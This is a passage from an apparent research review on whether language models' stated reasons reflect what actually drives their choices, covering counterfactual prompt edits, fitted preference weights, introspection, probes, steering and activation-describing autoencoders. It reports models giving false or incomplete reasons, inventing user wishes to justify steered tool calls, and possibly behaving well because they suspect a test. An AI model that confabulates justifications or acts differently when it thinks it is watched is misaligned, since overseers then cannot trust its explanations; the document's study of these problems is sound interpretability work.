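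Further edits ruled out other explanations. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when given the function without the surrounding program, so the rest of the code wasn't the cause. It still made the mistake 73% of the time when a comment explained what the two numbers did. Naming the numbers "upper" and "lower" produced the mistake in 57% of responses, and naming them "range" and "offset" produced it in about 20%. Gemma seems to have read the names as a description of the result, even though it had traced each step of the calculation correctly.

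When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, they also found false reasons in ordinary tasks. In one task, a user asked the model to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its chain of thought explained that the show "was a big hit". When the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as popular.

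### Can anyone predict the effect of an edit?

CHIVE's records can also be used to test explanations, since a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what would change it. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

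They gave Opus three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in plain language. A natural-language autoencoder produces a written description of them. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. All three had helped researchers discover hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

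The table shows how well three predictors separated true claims about Gemma from false ones. The score is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
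| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, even after Karvonen and colleagues tried different settings and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts overnight. The tools often reported both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in three.

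In one case, Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Opus had answered correctly when it didn't have the autoencoder.

This is evidence against reading activations as a shortcut to finding the causes of ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't cover tools that change a model's activations. The researchers excluded those because changing the model and watching the result would come close to running the experiment. They also note that people most need such tools when no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

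### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on CHIVE's results to say, after one of their own responses, whether a particular edit would have changed their behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 examples that Opus had produced, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 that it had produced by investigating itself.

The researchers tested both models on planted hints, which weren't part of this training. In one test, the user gave an opinion about whether someone in a story had behaved badly. In the other, the prompt suggested an answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. Recall is how often a model predicted a change when removing the hint would have changed its answer. Specificity is how often it predicted no change when removing the hint would have made no difference.

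| | User's opinion: recall | User's opinion: specificity | Exam hint: recall | Exam hint: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 91% | 83% | 47% |
| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3-8B | 67% | 88% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 100% | 19% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 100% | 45% | 99% |
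| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 97% | 62% | 97% |

Before training, the smaller model attributed its answer to the hint almost every time and the larger one almost never did, so neither model's explanations were a good guide to when the hint mattered. Training improved both, though the larger model still missed most of the effects. On new cases that CHIVE had found, both trained models did about as well as Opus.

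The models don't seem to have learned this through introspection. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true with the roles reversed. Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing people's self-knowledge by comparing them with an outsider, and the models showed no sign of self-knowledge on this test. Other researchers have found some self-knowledge using the same two models and planted hints, so the question isn't settled. Either way, a model can give useful warnings about its behaviour without special access to itself.

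Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. When the researchers asked "why did you answer X?", the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't. The larger model did better, citing it in 61% and 31% of those cases, respectively. On CHIVE's own cases, both models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. A judge who scored those explanations on how much they resembled good causal analysis would have rated them highly.

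### What changing the input can miss

An edit often changes more than the tester intended. A different first name can suggest a different sex, ethnicity, age or social class, and any of these might affect a hiring decision. Arcuschin and colleagues' system gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the unusual combination as well as the religion. CHIVE used a model to look for edits that changed several things, and discarded about a tenth of its claims for that reason. Using several names of each kind, or several wordings of the same edit, makes it less likely that a quirk of one version explains the result.

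Nobody can test an influence they haven't thought of. Automated searches help, but they can miss influences too. CHIVE investigates behaviour that looks unexpected, so it could overlook a rejection letter that cites a gap in someone's CV, which looks normal. It also needs large effects. An edit that changed 4% of hiring decisions would be hard to distinguish from random variation in 30 responses, and would fall far below the 50-point shift required for a claim to count as true.

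The test can also fail when a decision has several sufficient causes. Suppose a model would reject a candidate for either her name or her career gap alone. It would still reject her if only one of them were changed, so a tester who made one edit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem inside models, which can reach √144 = 12 by calculating it or by remembering it, so blocking one route leaves the answer unchanged. Testers can address this by changing factors together, but ten factors already make 45 pairs to test.

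The opposite problem arises when two causes have to be present together. In the code example, replacing the name "max" alone reduced Gemma's mistakes from 87% to about 17%, and replacing "min" alone reduced them to about 7%. The two reductions add up to about 150 percentage points, more than the 87 points there were to remove. An explanation that cited only one of the names would pass a counterfactual test, as would a more complete explanation that cited both.

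Finally, a model may leave out a cause of its choice without saying anything false. When a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the first fascist dictator, 29 of 30 responses described a Wilson who sought peace. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced this to 3 of 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had evidently overridden the request. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, the model planned the timeline without discussing his character. Unlike the remark about a hit show, these chains of thought contained no false reason for the choice, but a reader couldn't have predicted the peaceful Wilson from them.

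An omission from the stated reasoning matters less when readers can fill it in themselves. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. But readers can't fill in the influence of a candidate's name, because they have no reason to assume that it played a part.

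## Studies that compare reported weights with fitted weights

Changing one detail of an input shows whether that detail matters. But most decisions depend on several factors, and a tester may also want to know how much each one counts. Researchers can estimate these weights from a large set of a model's choices, then ask the model for its own estimates. Morris and colleagues did the same with people choosing homes and films.

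### Choosing between flats

Suppose a model chooses between pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and noise. The tester invents hundreds of pairs, setting the three values independently, and records which flat the model picks. For each pair, the tester subtracts the second flat's values from the first's and divides each difference by the attribute's full range, so that pounds and square metres share a scale. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

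P(first flat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × rent difference + w₂ × size difference + w₃ × noise difference))

The table applies a set of fitted weights to one pair, in which the first flat is cheaper, smaller and slightly quieter.

| | Fitted weight | First flat minus second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | −3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Size | +2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Noise | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, so the regression gives the first flat a 67% chance. The tester then asks the model, in a new conversation, how much each attribute counts on a scale from −100 to 100. Suppose it answers −50 for rent, 80 for size and −20 for noise. Those answers have a correlation of 0.98 with the fitted weights, but the model put size first, although rent counted most. Some studies measure the correlation and others check only the top attribute, so their scores aren't comparable.

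### Preferences that a model can't guess

Most people want cheap, large, quiet flats. If a model chooses as most people would, it could use common sense to describe its weights fairly well, without knowing anything about itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models arbitrary preferences.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats or Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each kind of choice had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights. The models couldn't infer the weights from common sense about flats, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

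The researchers tested whether the trained models could have guessed their weights by common sense, since they might have learned the random preferences imperfectly and kept some ordinary ones. They asked the original models the same questions, and the answers were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights. The researchers also asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices.

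| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model's reports and fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody instilled, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody instilled, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

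The models had therefore learned something they could report, although nobody had trained them to report it. But a correlation of 0.54 doesn't show that they could report how large each weight was. When weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that always answered +50 or −50, and was always right about whether an attribute counted for or against an option, would score about 0.87. If it got the direction right four times in five, it would score about 0.52.

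For the fourth row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows come from 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had not been taught any preferences. The improvement there is encouraging because people mostly want to know about preferences that nobody deliberately instilled in a model. However, the models could use common sense to report these weights more accurately, since it probably also shaped their choices.

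Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the scale. The researchers asked "how heavily" the model had weighted each attribute, and a model might answer +80 for rent because rent mattered a lot, even though high rent counted against a flat. Examples of correct reports would teach it to write −80. Asking separately about direction and importance would show how much of the gain came from this.

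This experiment gave the models no incentive to hide anything. But a hiring model that loses points for disclosing that it used a forbidden note might not report the note's weight accurately, even if it can.

### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested preferences that models already had. In each problem, the model chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model answered in a single line, such as "A. Safety", giving its choice and the attribute that mattered most.

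The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning. They fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. They showed every problem in four layouts and collected three answers to each. The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that gave all attributes equal weight. The attribute that the model named had the largest contribution in 61.0% of cases.

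That 61.0% is hard to interpret without knowing the score a model would get by chance and the highest score it could plausibly reach. The attribute with the largest contribution always favours the option that the regression predicts, so if the model chose the other option, any sensible reason for its choice counts as a mismatch. The regression predicted 80.4% of choices correctly, so the score could hardly exceed 80%. Where the prediction was correct, the match was about 76% (61.0/80.4). But often only one or two attributes favour an option, so if the researchers drew the ratings evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match roughly 60% of the time or more.

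The match varied widely around the average, from 36.8% on software for GPT-5-nano with less reasoning to 85.2% on policies for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning. More reasoning improved the match for both GPT-5 models and Qwen on all three topics. The match fell for Ministral, but the researchers had to compare two separately trained versions of that model.

Some mismatches were near ties. The model's stated top attribute differed from the regression's 42% of the time when the two largest contributions were close, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly stood out. Other ways of fitting the choices gave the same top attribute as the regression in 93–96% of cases, so the regression is occasionally wrong about which attribute came first.

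Freedman and Toni therefore tested 314 of the cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one the regression identified. They removed each attribute in turn and ran the model again. Removing the regression's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. Some of these changes are due to chance, because in the main experiment two answers to the same problem disagreed 27% of the time with nothing removed. Still, the regression was clearly better at predicting which removal would change the model's choice.

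The stated reasons weren't arbitrary, however. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, models named the new attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

### Influences missing from the list

Reported weights cover only the attributes that the tester lists. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models recommend one of five invented hotels, in about 3,000 sets per model. They randomised each hotel's position in the list as well as its price, guest rating and other attributes. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0.

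The rank correlation between the reasons models gave and the measured importance of the attributes ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. Models cited the brand too often, since belonging to a chain changed a hotel's chance of being chosen by only 1.8 points. A hotel's place in the list also influenced their choices, but they didn't mention it. Being first was worth about as much as a $12 cut in the nightly price, and far more in one model. The results were similar whether models gave their reasons before or after choosing.

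"Communication skills" on a CV are harder to measure than rent or list position. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated real ones. The two were almost unrelated on average when the researchers used automatic measures of the text to score the qualities people had named, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of the same qualities. An apparent gap between stated and fitted weights can therefore come from a poor measure of what the person or model meant.

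### A learned fact or a report of the process?

Training a model on Macbeth's choices might make it choose low ceilings for him and, separately, teach it that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then describe his preferences correctly by recalling that fact, even if the fact played no part in its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that this could explain several results, including those of the study they worked on together. They warn that reports based on recalled facts may be wrong in situations unlike the training, whereas a report that depends on the process it describes is more likely to stay accurate.

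Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that this can happen. They trained models to report a single internal number, such as the activation of one neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the number with another, the reports often didn't reflect the change, so the models must have been estimating the number from something else. Training on replaced values largely fixed the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

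In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a higher standard. They say introspection requires information that isn't available from the input, and that the model must also represent its own processing as such. An internal state that merely causes the model to say something true about itself wouldn't be enough. They call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The experiment meets their first condition, at least when the model is compared with an observer who hasn't seen its choices, but doesn't establish whether the model meets the second.

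Singh and colleagues ran experiments to re-examine other evidence for introspection. In one earlier study, models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well using only the words in the input, and that models did little better than chance when the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text. In another test, models that could apparently detect tampering with their activations also reported tampering when a prompt only told them to be obsessed with a topic. These results are good reasons for caution, but neither experiment tested reports of decision weights.

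The second condition is probably stricter than a reviewer needs. If rent drives a model's choices, and this causes the model to report that rent counts most, the reviewer has learned an actual reason whether or not the model represents its own processing. But the report must depend on whatever drives the choices. Otherwise, further training could change the choices without changing the report.

### What changes when reports become accurate

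Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that dependence inside a model. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences, but never on reports. After 1,000 training steps, its fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reported weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the fitted ones. By step 3,000, those correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

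A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers removed the effects of training from one group of layers at a time and found that information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the model that gave accurate reports. They suspect that the information had moved to where the parts of the model that already put things into words could use it.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Qwen3-14B learned the preferences but couldn't report them when training could change all 40 of its layers. Its reports were much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When only later layers could change, the reports were no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Two smaller models trained on all their layers also tended to report the opposite of what they did, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

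Finally, the researchers compared 32 pairs of models, each trained on one new character. One model in each pair started from the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other from the late version. They estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect on the other task.

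This is evidence that choosing and reporting can draw on the same information. It doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because that information might be a fact about Macbeth that the model uses for both. But a fact the model uses to choose is an actual reason for its choices, so the distinction between recalling a fact and reporting the process matters less here than it first seems.

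The difference in similarity might, however, reflect the late version's extra training, because every model with accurate reports started from that version and every model with inaccurate reports started from the early one. Within the early version, characters with more accurate reports showed more similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20 and barely distinguishable from zero. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the measure can't show whether any one model's reports are grounded in its choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for unrelated reasons.

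### From general weights to one decision

Comparing reported and fitted weights works well for general tendencies. A company could find out whether its hiring model gives references more weight than it reports, and whether rewarding the model for good justifications makes the difference larger or smaller. The company should use invented applications in which the attributes vary independently. In real applications, career gaps may correlate with motherhood, and a regression that includes only the gaps would attribute the effect of motherhood to them as well.

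The weights are much less useful for explaining why the model rejected a particular candidate. In the example of the flats, rent has the largest weight, but it can't explain a choice between two flats with the same rent. The tester can account for this by calculating each attribute's contribution for that pair, as Freedman and Toni did. Even so, the regression predicts that the model will choose the smaller, cheaper flat only 67% of the time. If the model picks the larger flat, size is the only listed attribute that favours it, but the model may have picked it by chance or because it came second in the list.

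Fitted weights are also averages over many decisions, and they may not describe how the model made any one of them. Suppose the model decides half of its cases by rent alone and the other half by noise alone. The regression would give both attributes a similar weight. If the model reported that rent and noise count about equally, its report would match the fitted weights almost perfectly but misdescribe every decision.

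## Interventions on the model's activations and reasoning text

Fitted weights describe a model's decisions on average. To study how a model reaches a single decision, researchers can examine and change its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or the reasoning it writes before it answers.

### Reading and pushing a decision

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations at one point in the text, usually a list of thousands of numbers, and predicts something such as the model's coming decision. Researchers record the activations in many cases where they know what the model went on to do, then fit a weight to each number, as in a regression. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contained information about the decision, but the model may not have used it.

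Steering tests this by changing the activations. In a common version, researchers average the activations that came before one decision, do the same for the opposite decision, and subtract:

v = average before "yes" − average before "no"

They then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is running. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) before a yes and (1, 2) before a no. Then v is the difference, (2, −1), and adding it to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the average before a yes.

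In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes could predict the decision before the models had written any reasoning. They scored above 0.9 on two benchmarks, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Part of that score may reflect the request more than the model's decision. For example, some requests came with no tools, so the request alone was enough to predict the outcome.

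Steering gives better evidence. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the decision, with 100 cases for each figure.

| | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call benchmark | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL benchmark | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call benchmark | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL benchmark | 58% | 79% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7–79%.) Pushing the activations in an unrelated direction taken from a set of true-or-false problems reversed no decisions.

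In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noticed the same problem, speculated about what the user might want, and set the volume to 100.

Two AI judges compared responses with and without steering. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the responses in which steering had made the model call a tool. In 108 of these, the model had invented a fact, a setting or a user's wish to justify the call. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it for weak reasons. The judges knew which response was steered, which may have made them more likely to find fault with it.

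Invention was much rarer when steering prevented a tool call, at 4 of 88 responses. The models mostly hesitated or wavered. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen expressed doubt about whether it also needed the state, then asked the user for more details. Calling a tool often requires information the user hasn't given, but a model can nearly always find some real uncertainty to justify not calling one.

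### How far the likeness to choice blindness goes

These responses resemble the explanations people gave for choosing a photograph they had actually rejected. But the card trick changed only what people were told about their choice, and they explained it afterwards, so the explanation can't have caused the choice. Steering, by contrast, changes the decision itself, and the model writes its reasoning before it acts, so the thought that the user might want the volume turned up may have led Qwen to call the tool. If so, it was an actual reason, though a bad one, and the explanation was incomplete because it left out the steering.

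A closer human parallel is a split-brain case that Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Surgeons had separated the two hemispheres of a patient's brain. Researchers showed a chicken claw to the hemisphere that controls speech and a snow scene to the other. The patient's left hand picked out a picture of a shovel. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, and the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

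*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the card trick, which altered models' beliefs about what the user had requested. When the prompt contradicted the altered belief, the models sometimes explained the conflict by inventing a mistake by the user.

Some evidence suggests that steering works partly through the written reasoning. On When2Call, steering induced tool calls in 62% of cases when Qwen reasoned first and in only 29% when it didn't. If steering had overwritten a decision made in advance, reasoning shouldn't have made that decision easier to reverse. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model throughout the response, so longer responses also received more steering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards emotions such as fear while they made choices about risk. In several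 tasks, steering only the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering the whole response.

### Answers formed before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models without special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five.

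| | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. That makes sense if the model works out many of those answers while it writes.

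Steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction. But random pushes also changed many answers, up to about half, the rate expected if they left a model guessing between yes and no. The difference was clearest in the larger models, where random pushes changed fewer answers.

When steering produced a wrong answer, some models generated a false premise that supported it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others generated true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues take the second pattern as evidence that the answer doesn't always depend on the reasoning. But they concede that they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, which may have changed the last few words directly. They also had little success steering a model that did have special training in reasoning.

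A model may still change an answer it formed in advance. In one further test, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, and the models usually gave the same answer, so they seldom needed the text. But in another, the researchers supplied reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and every model changed its answer to more than half of the questions about anachronisms.

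### Why an early leaning doesn't make reasoning idle

A probe may predict a decision correctly by detecting something that later leads the model to that decision. Suppose a job requires a nursing licence and the applicant has none. A probe could detect the missing licence before the model writes anything and predict a rejection. But the model might reject her only because it then writes that the job requires a licence, and deleting that sentence might reverse the decision.

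A model's leaning can also change as it reasons. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, the probe's reading before the reasoning matched its reading at the end more than 80% of the time. The leaning may have changed in the remaining cases, which could be nearly a fifth of the total.

How early a probe can read the answer from a model's activations depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly tested recall, probes could identify the final answer well before another model could infer it from the text. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. Much of that reasoning was therefore probably unnecessary. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed,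 and stopping early cut only 30%. Backtracking and other signs of reconsideration appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot, so they don't seem to have been just for show.

*Why2Speak* used a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations to predict whether the model would decide to speak up in a group conversation. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the conversation. Its score stayed near that level for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. After the researchers trained the same model to give its decision without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything. Training on decisions alone can therefore produce a model that decides before it writes, and any explanation it then gave would come too late to affect the decision.

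Late probe readings also need careful interpretation, because a probe may be detecting the next words instead of a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations just before it first named a wrong one. One probe identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the model's final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to identify, and Han and colleagues couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

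### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can test more directly whether the reasoning text affects the answer by changing the text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model reached a wrong answer.

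| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma nearly always reached the right answer in school maths even when the reasoning text contained an error, but it often followed errors in harder problems. The kind of error doesn't explain this difference, because it remained when Jia and Mu changed only numbers. Those errors spoiled 3.9% of Gemma's answers in school maths and 64.5% in difficult multi-step arithmetic. Difficulty also depends on the model. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of questions and followed more errors. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in reasoning, followed far fewer, perhaps because it had learned to check its work.

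The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. People who checked a random sample of Gemma's responses attributed 24% of the outcomes on hard problems to the planted error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They attributed 15% to it on exam questions and 0% on school maths, so hard problems still had the highest rate.

If a model ignores an error inserted into its reasoning text, that doesn't prove the original step was useless. The model may rely on "three boxes" while that figure is right, then go back to the question when someone changes it to seven. If the model follows the error, the text affects the answer, but it may not report everything that produced the answer, as Jia and Mu point out.

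Jia and Mu also found that a probe's direction may give little control over behaviour. Their probes predicted fairly well whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an error. But steering along a single direction made no reliable difference, and steering along a combination of eight changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error.

### Filler as a control

*Why2Speak* used neutral filler to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of disrupting its format. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, but this doesn't by itself show that the missing half was important. Replacing all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without its reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time, so any disruption pushed it toward speaking.

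Decisions stayed the same 12.6 percentage points more often when the model kept the first half of its real reasoning than when it had only filler. This difference between the two figures is a better estimate of the influence of content. However, in three training runs with the same reward for accuracy, the estimate was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points.

The same kind of control would work for a single stated reason. Suppose a hiring model rejects a candidate in 90 of 100 runs that continue from its original reasoning. A tester replaces the sentence about her career gap with a neutral one of the same length, and rejections fall to 60. The tester should then go back to the original reasoning and do the same to a seemingly irrelevant sentence, such as one about the CV's layout. If rejections stay near 90, the career gap probably mattered, but if they also fall to 60, the disruption from replacing a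 sentence could explain the whole change.

### Descriptions of activations

A probe can detect only what researchers have trained it to detect, whereas a natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that uses two copies of a model. The first turns an activation, h, into a short description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone, producing ĥ. Training rewards the first copy for reducing the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². For three Claude models, the reconstructed activations captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

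In its public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic said that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld object that the reward supports a much weaker claim, because the second copy can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description doesn't correctly say what the activation does.

Their example is a two-part description of an activation: it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second part doesn't raise the score by being true. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. A reward for persuasive justifications has the same weakness.

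Researchers can test what an activation does by changing it. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The experimenters had found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have made no difference.

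Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran tests of this kind. According to one description of an activation, Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word may only have selected a different activation, and that the evidence for what the activation does came from watching the model's output. Both points are true, but they are a reason to run such tests more often, and in this case the description did lead to a successful prediction.

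Their objection is stronger where a suitable test is hard to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for signs that a model believed it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. These signs became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But they would also have become less common if the activations only reflected how artificial the prompts looked, without any belief about a test.

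The descriptions also contain invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported claims. A richer training signal preserved the gain in usefulness and limited the increase in unsupported claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that publicly released autoencoders mostly summarise the model's input, often with made-up quotations. Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps predict how a model responds to edited prompts, and a summary of the input alone gives little help with such predictions.

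Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and treating any claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until someone has changed the activation and checked the result. If an activation in a hiring model were described as "rejecting her because of the career gap", a reviewer could accept this as a sign that the model had registered the gap. To find out whether the gap caused the rejection, someone would still have to alter that activation, or remove the gap from the CV, and see whether the decision changed.

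## Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Developers can also use the results of such tests to train a model. Suppose a hiring model gives a candidate's career gap as its reason for rejecting her. A second model can use that explanation to predict what the hiring model would decide if she had no gap. The developer then removes the gap from her application, runs the hiring model again, and rewards the explanation if the prediction was right. A persuasive explanation gets no reward if it leads to a wrong prediction.

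### Counterfactual Simulation Training

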